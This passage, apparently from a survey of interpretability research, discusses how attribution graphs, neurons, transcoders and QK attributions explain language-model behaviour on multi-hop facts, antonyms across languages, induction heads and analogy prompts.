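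The choice of prompts and measure also matters. Completing either version of the sentence about secretaries takes nearly the same knowledge of English, and most of its effect cancels out when the researchers subtract one verb's logit from the other's. Fixing the remaining neurons at their average values also preserves much of this shared knowledge, all of which is needed to predict the next word of an arbitrary passage.

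Neurons can therefore describe one narrow contrast compactly but still be a poor way to summarise everything a model does on a page of text. Arora and colleagues have a fair complaint that Anthropic never tried gradient-based tracing on the full set of neurons. But their benchmark compared neurons with autoencoders, so it doesn't show that neurons match transcoders.

### The debate over neurons in late 2026

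In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks much apparent polysemanticity arises as a neuron's role spreads to related cases during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

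A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts.

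The sparsity result looks less impressive in absolute numbers. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are far higher than the 200 neurons that were enough for verb agreement, which supports the view that the answer depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to explain. The group had not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

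*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a report from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects, and the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

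In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that every neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A few Texas neurons are therefore unlikely to be the only place where Llama links Dallas to its state.

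Superposition may still exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress many features into the residual stream, but doing the same in the neurons would cause too much interference. Part of the evidence is that the VPD method, which divides up a model's weights, found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder experiments also suggest that features align with neurons, since the features that reappeared from different random starts mostly matched single neurons.

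### What this adds to the case for a Texas step

The Llama result greatly weakens the objection that the Texas step is an artefact of a transcoder. Training a transcoder can produce a feature that the model doesn't have. But the Texas neurons are part of the model itself, and suppressing them changed its answer in the expected way, so the step can't be a transcoder artefact, at least in Llama.

The neuron result is less direct evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Finding a Texas step in one model makes a similar mechanism in another more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the features found there are faithful. Hanna and colleagues' work on Gemma adds a third model, and it would be odd to find the same false step using both features and neurons in models from three companies.

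Arora and colleagues already knew the Haiku graph when they selected 23 of the 257 neurons, so the match between the six groups is weaker evidence than it looks. They later replaced this manual selection with ADAG, which groups and labels such neurons automatically, and again got an interpretable circuit for the task. The steering results are evidence that a representation of Texas influences which capital the model names, but they don't show that recognising the city and retrieving its state are cleanly separate.

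Neither neuron graphs nor transcoder graphs show how the model computes its attention patterns, since both methods freeze them. The neuron experiments also don't show how much of the support for "Austin" bypasses Texas. A closer comparison would trace the same prompt in the same model with both neurons and transcoder features, then suppress the Texas neurons and check whether the Texas features weaken too.

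## Antonyms and the part played by attention

In the Dallas graph, attention mostly moves information. The model computes "Texas" at the city's name, and attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. To complete "The opposite of 'small' is", the model must also turn "small" into "big". Lindsey and colleagues traced this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with its French and Chinese translations. Their graphs explain a good deal about how the model handles the three languages, but not why "small" turns into "big".

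The French version is "Le contraire de 'petit' est", which the model completes with "grand", and the Chinese one asks about 小. The three graphs have the same outline:

- At the word for "small", early features represent the size part of its meaning.
- At the last token, "antonym" features are active in the middle layers. In other texts, they are active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective.
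- The "small" features lead to "large" features that respond to many languages.
- Features for the language of the text, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French, lead to features that produce the word in that language.

The shared supernodes contain 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three prompts but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. A feature can be active but have little influence on the answer, so the model seems to have a common set of features but to rely on different ones in each language. The 20 out of 27 figure also excludes the language-specific supernodes, so it overstates how much of the whole circuit the languages share.

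To see whether this sharing was typical, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and their translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If an English paragraph activated 100 features and its French translation 80, with 60 in common, the overlap would be 60/120, or 0.5. They also compared pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features near the start and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, and those in the middle were shared more often. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

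### Changing one part at a time

Lindsey and colleagues divide the task into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. If the model handles these separately, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other two.

| Part | Where its features are | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
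| Operand | Early layers, at "small", "petit" or 小 | Features for the heat-related meaning of "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that these parts of the circuit aren't specific to one language.

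In the first swap, the researchers suppressed the antonym features and added the synonym features at six times their activation on "A synonym of 'small' is". The answer began to change when the synonym features reached about four times their level on that prompt, with little difference between the three languages. No ordinary prompt would activate the features so strongly, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the model normally handles synonyms. The similarity between languages is more informative, because French and Chinese would probably have needed higher activation if the features worked better in English.

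The swap also weakened the "say large" features, as the graph predicted. Features earlier in the path couldn't change, because the intervention came after them.

Antonym and synonym features have opposite functions, but their vectors are not opposites. Every pair of their encoder vectors has a positive dot product, so similar inputs tend to activate both. This would make sense if both respond partly to a request for a related word. The lowest dot product between their decoder vectors was only slightly negative, so suppressing the antonym features is not the same as adding synonym features.

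For the second swap, many features at the word "small" seemed to respond only to that word. The researchers instead changed the size-related features because these had the most influence in the graph.

### English as the default language

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether models translate everything into English internally. Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position. They think, for two reasons, that Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features in its middle layers but treats English as the default when it produces a word.

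The shared "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. To produce "grand" or 大, the model relies more on additional features for saying that word in that language.

The second reason is a double negative. The features for an English quotation mark promote "large" mostly indirectly, by suppressing other features that would lower its logit and raise the logits of equivalent words in languages such as French. In this account, French text has to activate the features that English text mostly suppresses.

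Turning off the features for another language should then make a model default to English. Hanna and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which the model normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set a group of Spanish features to −2 times their normal values while the model wrote several tokens, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics", although they had added no English features. But this group is labelled "Spanish / non-English text" in their graph, and a negative multiple of a "non-English" feature may itself push the model towards English. Setting the features to zero would have been a fairer test of whether the model defaults to English.

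A model trained without English can show whether the shared features depend on it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and gave every feature a multilingual score:

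H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

Here p_l is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language l. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in all five scores 1, and one split evenly between two scores 0.43.

Average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever the proportion of English. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6 of 12. Shared features can therefore form without English. The researchers' four-layer models did not have this pattern, so it may appear only in deeper models.

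The default seems to depend on the training text. Each language had a few features that were active on at least half of its tokens, and the dominant language had fewer of these than the others. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs less explicit signal for the language it produces most often.

Their results also limit what the antonym prompt can show about language in general. After the quotation mark in "The opposite of 'men' is", they found early features for the output language, much like those in Haiku, but they did not find them consistently on other prompts. More often, the output language depended on features in the last layers. When the researchers switched off one language's late features and added another's, the answer in the new language rose considerably in the ranking, but getting the model to predict exactly the right word usually took further changes.

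### The missing explanation for the main edge

The most important edge in the antonym graphs runs from "small" to "large". It passes through attention heads, so its weight depends on how strongly the last token attends to the word "small". The local replacement model holds these attention weights constant. If the antonym features work by changing the attention weights, the graph cannot show it.

Lindsey and colleagues believe this is what happens. Their diagrams show the link between "antonym" and "large" as a dotted line because the tracing method couldn't establish it. They describe the case as a kind of "counterexample" that exposes a weakness of their approach.

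The swaps showed that the antonym features affect the answer, but not how. Constrained patching normally keeps attention patterns at their recorded values. If it did so in these experiments, the antonym features must also have some effect that doesn't depend on changing where the heads attend.

The problem is easiest to see with a repeated name. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than to "visiting" or "sad". The older induction circuit, which researchers described in 2021 in much smaller models, does explain this. The model attends to "Sally" because the current word is "Aunt" and "Sally" followed the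 last "Aunt".

Many researchers still build graphs with this limitation. Hanna and colleagues warn that transcoder circuits often leave out features relevant to attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also freezes attention patterns and notes that the edges in its graphs leave out a feature's effect on those patterns.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Anthropic addressed this problem on 31 July 2025 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains a head's attention with QK attributions, which divide the head's attention score for two positions among pairs of features.

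Let x_q be the residual stream vector at the query position, where the head is gathering information, and x_k the vector at the key position, where it might look. Before the softmax, the head's score for this pair of positions is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of features, a constant bias b and an error e:

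x_q = Σ_i a_i v_i + b + e_q

x_k = Σ_j a_j v_j + b + e_k

Here a is a feature's activation and v is its direction. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of features,

contribution of i and j = a_i a_j · (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

plus terms that involve the biases and errors. All the terms together add up exactly to the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs of features, so the researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

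An antonym feature could control an edge without being part of it, as in this invented example. Suppose an "opposite" feature at the last token has an activation of 2, an "adjective" feature at "petit" has an activation of 3, and v_iᵀ W_QK v_j is 0.5 for this pair. Together they add 3 to the attention score. Other terms add 1, and the only competing position has a score of 2.

| | Score for "petit" | Score for the other position | Attention to "petit" |
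|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| "Opposite" feature switched off | 1 | 2 | 27% |

Switching off the "opposite" feature would cut the head's contribution to the "small"–"large" edge by more than two-thirds. A graph with frozen attention would keep the attention weight at 88 per cent, so it would predict no change in that edge.

The table also shows a limitation of the method. QK attributions explain each score, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores compare. The head might attend to "petit" because "petit" has a high score or because the other positions have low ones. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

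Word order can also make attention scores harder to explain in terms of features. Many models use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key calculations according to position. Part of the score then depends on information that isn't in the residual stream, so no feature represents it.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining the attention of every one of a model's many heads would be pointless, so a researcher first needs to know which heads carry the edge in question. Kamath and colleagues call each head's share of an edge its head loading.

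These loadings are hard to calculate in transcoder graphs, even with cross-layer transcoders, because each edge adds up every route through the layers in between. With ten heads per layer plus the residual stream, five layers give 11⁵, or 161,051, possible routes, before counting the different token positions along the way.

The researchers considered three ways to break long routes into short ones. They chose to train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. The other two options were multi-token transcoders, which imitate attention layers, and sparse autoencoders trained on the output of each attention layer. Both let errors build up in the residual stream, and so much of the influence in the resulting graphs came from error nodes that the graphs explained little.

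The part of such an edge that goes through attention is a sum over the heads in one layer:

Σ_h a_s a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h

Here s is the source feature and t the target, V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and attention_h is how much the target's position attends to the source's. Each term is one head's loading. If the two activations together contribute a factor of 6, a head with a middle factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. Another head with 0.2 and 0.1 has a loading of 0.12, so the first head is the one to investigate. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP layer and the direct path along the residual stream.

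The new graphs can show more about attention, but they are less reliable for MLP layers. Without transcoders, an edge has to pass through the MLP layer's real neurons, so its weight may hold only for that exact prompt or be impossible to interpret. This problem led Dunefsky and colleagues to use transcoders.

Other attempts had shown how hard it is to get both. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe training a wide replacement for an attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but they couldn't solve the training problems. Autoencoders on attention outputs made graphs somewhat easier to read, but most of their features resembled those in ordinary graphs or were easy to guess from them. The autoencoders also couldn't show where the attention patterns came from, which Jermyn and colleagues call the core remaining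 problem.

### From "Aunt Sally" to "petit"

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found both halves of the induction circuit. At the first "Sally", a set of heads attends to the title before the name. First-name features on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side, and the heads copy over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", another set of heads attends to "Sally" because these heads attend to names in general, and especially to the names of aunts or uncles.

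To test this, the researchers changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores for the important heads. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This test is more precise than suppressing a feature everywhere, because it changes the attention scores without changing the information the heads can copy from "Sally".

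It required changing roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads make up for it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. Experiments that freeze attention can therefore make a group of heads look more essential than it is.

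One head can combine separate rules. In a version of the prompt with the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The head matched "Mary" features on the query side with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and it matched "name of aunt/uncle" features on both sides. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contributed little. A head with only one query direction and one key direction couldn't produce this pattern, because any such head that responded to both matching pairs would also respond to the mixed pairs.

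To study antonyms, Kamath and colleagues returned to the French prompt. They had suspected that the model has "opposite heads", which reverse the meaning of what they copy, but couldn't tell from the earlier graph what would trigger them. The head loadings now showed that a limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". The QK attributions for these heads included "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. So the last token contains the request for an opposite, and the heads attend to an adjective to apply it to.

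When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself, along with "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. General damage to the model would probably have produced unrelated words, so these mistakes suggest that the meaning of "petit" still reached the last token and that only the reversal failed.

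In the French test, near-synonyms appeared although nobody had added synonym features. Some of the effect of the earlier swap from antonyms to synonyms may therefore have come from suppressing the antonym features rather than from adding the synonym ones.

The same approach partly explained how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The correct option is B, and the original graph showed little more than an edge from the letter "B" to the answer. The new analysis found heads that respond on the key side to "correct answer" features, which are active around "1945". These heads tend to attend to correct answers somewhat all the time, and more strongly when the model is about to choose an option. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them to A or C.

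The graph only partly explains how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Features for 1945 as the end of the war appear to combine with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the trace stopped just before it would have shown how the model checks a fact. Attention can also be the only visible difference between two answers. In a question about whether a banana is yellow or red, for example, different heads carried similar information.

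### The same antonym in GPT-2

Another approach is to change the model to leave less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds an on/off gate to every connection between tokens in every head. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction error within a set limit. In GPT-2, only 0.22 per cent of the connections stayed open, and the average loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

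The paper then compares cross-layer transcoder graphs for the original and altered models. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", both graphs had an edge from "large" to the answer, "small". Explaining 80 per cent of that edge took more than forty heads in the original GPT-2 but only five in the altered one. All five read from "large" and wrote directly to the last token. Across ten graphs for different tasks, the altered model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of an edge. The time to analyse a graph fell from several hours to several minutes, because a closed connection can't contribute anything.

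The paper describes its antonym circuit as agreeing with the one in Haiku, but the two use "opposite" features differently. In Haiku, these features act on the query side, at the last token. In GPT-2, they act on the key side, together with the features for "large", while the query depends mainly on features for the quotation marks around the word. Either arrangement could work because "opposite" comes before the adjective. A model can mark the adjective as the word to reverse, or it can represent the request at the end of the prompt and attend from there to the adjective.

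The extra training could have caused this difference, because it changed GPT-2's attention patterns. The five-head circuit describes the altered model, so it doesn't show that the forty-odd heads in the original implement a messier version of the same circuit.

### Attention nodes and their limits

The OpenMOSS group's graphs, which have attention units as nodes, now include QK attributions. When a user selects one of these units in a graph for Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia lists the features and pairs of features that most influenced where it attended. One graph therefore contains both kinds of explanation. Neuronpedia's example uses the Dallas prompt.

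However, the attributions describe the replacement units. He et al. report that these units learn their own query and key calculations instead of simply copying the original heads, so a pair of features that explains a unit's attention might not explain the original model's attention.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes another drawback. Each of these units writes in a single direction, but copying a word in an induction circuit can involve a great many. The method would split the copying into many units, although it may be easier to understand as a single behaviour.

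HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is a tool for studying one attention head at a time across a wide range of text. It revealed "fuzzy" induction heads, which match words that are related but not identical. In a rhyming text, one such head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The QK attributions pair the sound of "gleam" with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

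Some fuzzy heads match antonyms, and others match words across languages. In a text that mentions "small dogs" and later "large", a fuzzy head that matches antonyms could attend from "large" to "dogs" and predict "dogs" again. It uses the opposite meaning only to determine where it attends, and copies what it finds there unchanged. The heads in the French circuit that turn "petit" into "grand" are different because they have to change the meaning of the information they move.

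The tool also shows that a label based on one prompt can be misleading. When Luger and colleagues looked again at a head from the multiple-choice circuit, none of the texts that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. In other texts, the head helped to classify the sentiment of a passage or follow a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers' best guess is that it finds content the model has marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced that this is a single role. Kamath and colleagues had already cautioned that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they studied. An "opposite head" could also have a broader role, or several.

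Even a correct explanation of one example may not generalize. One early head attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which is two tokens. The QK attributions suggest that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, for reasons they don't explain.

QK attributions can explain attention that looks random. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written Zambia features at that word, and the later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the later head's attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

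It is still unclear whether a single head is the right unit to study. Jermyn and colleagues found that when they tied each feature of a multi-token transcoder to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread some behaviours over several heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected this but had no confirmed example from a real language model. They had also studied only one pair of tokens at a time. A head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B, and looking at either pair alone would miss that rule.

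## Analogies and category completion

The word "opposite" in the antonym prompt specifies the operation, but "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:" contains no such word. To solve it as an analogy, a model has to infer from the first pair that a capital is followed by its country, then apply this to Copenhagen.

Ameisen and colleagues published two graphs of their 18-layer model completing this prompt with "Denmark", one with each kind of transcoder:

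| | Per-layer (PLT) | Cross-layer (CLT) |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Copenhagen features | A path of seven in a row | Collapsed into layer-1 features |
| Link between Copenhagen and Denmark features | They reinforce each other | Not visible |

The reinforcement works like a loop, although edges only run forward through the model. Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which strengthens Copenhagen features in later layers, and these strengthen more Denmark features. A missing feature is less likely to break the CLT's shorter paths, but the CLT's graph may omit a loop that the model has. Suppressing the first Denmark feature in the original model and checking whether the later Copenhagen features weaken would help determine whether the loop exists. The researchers used the prompt to compare transcoders and report no interventions on it.

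Their descriptions of the two graphs don't mention the relation between a capital and its country. The same features could appear if the model produced the country it associates with Copenhagen without using the first pair. A strong influence of the token "Croatia" on the answer would suggest that the first pair matters, but a weak one wouldn't rule it out, because "Croatia" could also act by changing the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

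### Separating analogy from recall

Changing the prompt is a more direct test. These four versions would each remove or alter one part of the analogy:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen: | Whether the city alone is enough to produce "Denmark" |
| Zagreb: :: Copenhagen: | Whether the model needs "Croatia" |
| Zagreb:Croatian :: Copenhagen: | Whether the first pair sets the type of answer, here "Danish" |
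| Zagreb:Slovenia :: Copenhagen: | Whether the model uses the relation, here a neighbouring country such as Sweden |

The last version matters because "Croatia" may only signal that a country comes next. The model can then produce "Denmark" from "some country" and "Copenhagen", without representing how Zagreb and Croatia are related.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used the first two kinds of control as a filter. One of their prompts was "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the correct answer is "George Orwell". They discarded an analogy like this if the model got it right from "1984 is to" alone or without "Jane Austen", or if it couldn't name both authors when asked directly. From the remaining analogies, they took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers for each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

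They then prevented the last token from attending to one term at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, while blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers lowered accuracy noticeably. The model therefore seems to gather the relevant information from the first pair at the second term, which would be "Croatia" in the Copenhagen prompt.

To see what those positions contained, Lee and colleagues copied the vectors there into a separate prompt that asks the model to describe them. Descriptions of the entities were about as good whether or not the model had solved the analogy. The relation, such as "author of", was much harder to recover when the model had failed. The model may partly infer the relation from the reading prompt, which supplies the other member of the pair. Given "Persuasion is to" and a vector for Jane Austen, a model could work out "author of"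 even if the vector didn't contain it. But this can't easily explain the gap between successes and failures, since the entities were readable in both.

Many errors seem to come from applying the relation to the new item rather than from finding it. The researchers took incorrect analogies and replaced the first pair with one from a correctly solved analogy of the same kind. This corrected 32 to 38 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied the vector at the second term onto the word "as", which corrected 26 to 38 per cent of those. The second range is for the best combination of layers, so it is probably too high.

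These results show that models can use a relation from the first pair when they have no shortcut, but not that a model does so for the Copenhagen prompt, which might well have failed the filter.

### Features labelled "analogies"

One set of analogy graphs does come with interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B* (Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) traces five prompts: "Paris is to France as Berlin is to", the same prompt with Rome or Tokyo in place of Berlin, "Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to", and "Fish is to water as bird is to". All five graphs shared 180 features, including one in layer 5 automatically labelled "analogies" and one in layer 8 labelled "analogies or comparisons".

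The overlap is less surprising because the prompts have similar wording. Three begin with the same five words, and all five contain "is to" twice, with "as" in between. Many shared features probably respond to this wording, and testing that would require a control sentence with the same words that isn't an analogy. The researchers compared their graphs with some for "The capital of X is", where the two analogy features were not among the most frequent. This would be expected if the features play a role in analogies or if they respond to "is to".

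Suppressing either feature alone left the model's answers to all the capital analogies unchanged. But when the researchers suppressed both features along with two other comparison features, the model answered "France" for Berlin, Rome and Tokyo. It still named a country, but its answer no longer depended on the second city. Alagbe and colleagues conclude that the four features together apply the relation to the second city.

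The model could also have fallen back on copying the only country in the prompt. The researchers' controls don't rule out general disruption, because they suppressed unrelated features one at a time. Ruling it out would require suppressing four unrelated features of similar strength at once. The other two analogies gave less tidy results. The model continued the teacher prompt with "be" and the bird prompt with "fish". It had already been unsure about the bird prompt, giving "air" a probability of only 12 per cent.

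In another test, they strengthened a feature from the Berlin graph, and the model completed "Madrid is to Spain as Berlin is to" with "Germany". This shows little, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway.

### Currencies and colours

For "Mexico:peso :: Europe:", there is a posted graph with labels but no published intervention. Hanna and colleagues annotated it for Gemma-2-2B along with two related prompts, and all three are among the graphs that Patel and colleagues later annotated automatically:

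| Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mexico:peso :: Europe: | euro |
| Mexico:peso :: US: | dollar |
| Mexico:Spanish :: US: | English |

In both sets of annotations, the dollar graph has one supernode for currency and another for the United States. Patel and colleagues describe the first as encoding the relation and the second as selecting "dollar". The labels fit a simpler account equally well, in which "peso" promotes currencies as outputs and "US" promotes "dollar".

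The second and third prompts form a useful control. They differ only in the second term, and the answer changes from "dollar" to "English", so the model can't be relying on "US" alone. But they don't separate the relation from the type of answer, because "peso" and "Spanish" also belong to different categories. A prompt such as "Germany:mark :: France:" would separate them better. A model that only combined "currency" with "France" would probably output "euro", while one that used the relation to a former currency would output "franc".

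The European version is the weakest test of the three because "Europe" begins with the letters of its answer, "euro", so a model could partly rely on spelling.

There is even less evidence for "grass: green sky: blue corn: yellow carrot: orange strawberry:". There appears to be no published circuit analysis of this prompt, with labels or interventions, so any account of how a model reaches "red" is a guess. At least three accounts are plausible. The model may use the pattern that each item is followed by its own colour. It may detect only that the answers are colours, and combine this with what it associates with strawberries. Or it may suppress the colours already in the prompt, which leaves red as the most obvious one.

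Three changes to the list would help to tell these apart:

- Scramble the colours, as in "grass: orange sky: yellow corn: blue carrot: green strawberry:". The answers are still colours but no longer match their items. If the model still says "red" with similar confidence, it didn't need the correct pairings.
- End with "cucumber:" instead of "strawberry:". The right answer, "green", is then a repeat.
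- Change the property, as in "salmon: fish oak: tree robin: bird strawberry:". The answer should become "fruit".

Comparing the graphs for the original and scrambled lists would be especially useful. Features for "colour" should appear in both, but features that depend on each item having its correct colour should weaken or vanish in the scrambled list's graph.

### How models pick up a relation from examples

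The colour list is a small case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers had found a compact internal representation of such tasks before attribution graphs existed. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed that a small number of attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. For a task t, they average each of these heads' outputs over many prompts and add up the averages:

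FV_t = Σ_a ā_t

Here ā_t is the average output of head a. When they add this function vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model still tends to perform the task. Other researchers independently found task vectors, which serve the same purpose. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers take these vectors directly from the residual stream, without first identifying which heads matter.

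Function vectors can help show whether a model has learned a relation or only a type of answer. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors often contain information about the set of possible outputs, such as colours, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vectors. A vector for "colour of" would therefore contain more than the information that the answer is a colour.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes an experiment similar to the scrambled colour list. It mixed up the answers in the examples for 40 tasks, then added the function vector for the correct task a third of the way through the layers. This restored accuracy to its level with correct examples in most of the models. The exception was Pythia 2.8B, possibly because its attention heads are unusually small.

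A function vector is a sum over whole heads, so it doesn't explain which features make up the task or how the examples produce them. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for those features in Gemma-1 2B, using prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". Passing a task vector through a sparse autoencoder gave them more than ten features, most of them irrelevant, because an average over many prompts is unlike anything the autoencoder saw in training. They instead adjusted the weights of the features, θ, to minimise

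L(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

where L(θ) is the model's prediction error on the task when they add the weighted features to its activations. The second term removes features that don't help. This cut the number of active features by 50 to 80 per cent with little loss of effect.

They found two kinds of feature that together describe a two-step process:

| Feature | Where it is active | Share of its activity there |
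|---|---|---|
| Task detection | On the answers in the examples, such as "cold" | 97% |
| Task execution | On the arrow just before an answer | 90% |

In ordinary text, an execution feature for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before "cold". Adding one execution feature to a prompt with no examples usually improved performance on one task and did not affect unrelated tasks. When the researchers removed the detection features while holding attention patterns fixed, the matching execution features weakened substantially, except in two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

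If the 18-layer model solves the Copenhagen prompt as an analogy in the same way, its graph should contain a detection feature at "Croatia" that feeds an execution feature at the final colon. An ordinary attribution graph could show this effect because it persists when attention is fixed. Suppressing the detection feature should then make "Denmark" less likely without weakening the Copenhagen features.

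A detection feature may still register only the category. One that Kharlapenko and colleagues show is labelled a country detector, but it isn't clear from the label whether the feature activates on any country or only on one that follows a capital city. Their circuits are also incomplete. Circuits with 500 nodes recovered about 60 per cent of the model's performance on average, and the search covered only layers 10 to 17 of 18.

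### Choosing a category and choosing a member

A category feature, such as "say a sport" or "say a capital", raises the logits of many possible answers, while a member feature favours one of them, as the basketball features do when the prompt names Michael Jordan. In the Dallas experiments, suppressing each kind in turn distinguished their effects. The currency graphs appear to contain groups of both kinds, but nobody has published the corresponding pair of experiments for them.

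Several members of a category can be active at once. Patel and colleagues found an example when Gemma completed "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best" with "Animated". The category was settled, but the graph had separate, competing groups for animation, documentaries and films in general, each supporting a different award.

Labels can blur the distinction between a category and a specific answer. On two prompts that ask in French and Spanish for the season after spring, the automatic method found a "say summer" group both times. Human annotators of the same graphs also used a summer group for one of them, but for the other they used a general group for seasons and times of year. A reader of that second graph would conclude that the model had represented only the category at that stage, but the difference may come entirely from how the annotators sorted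 the features.

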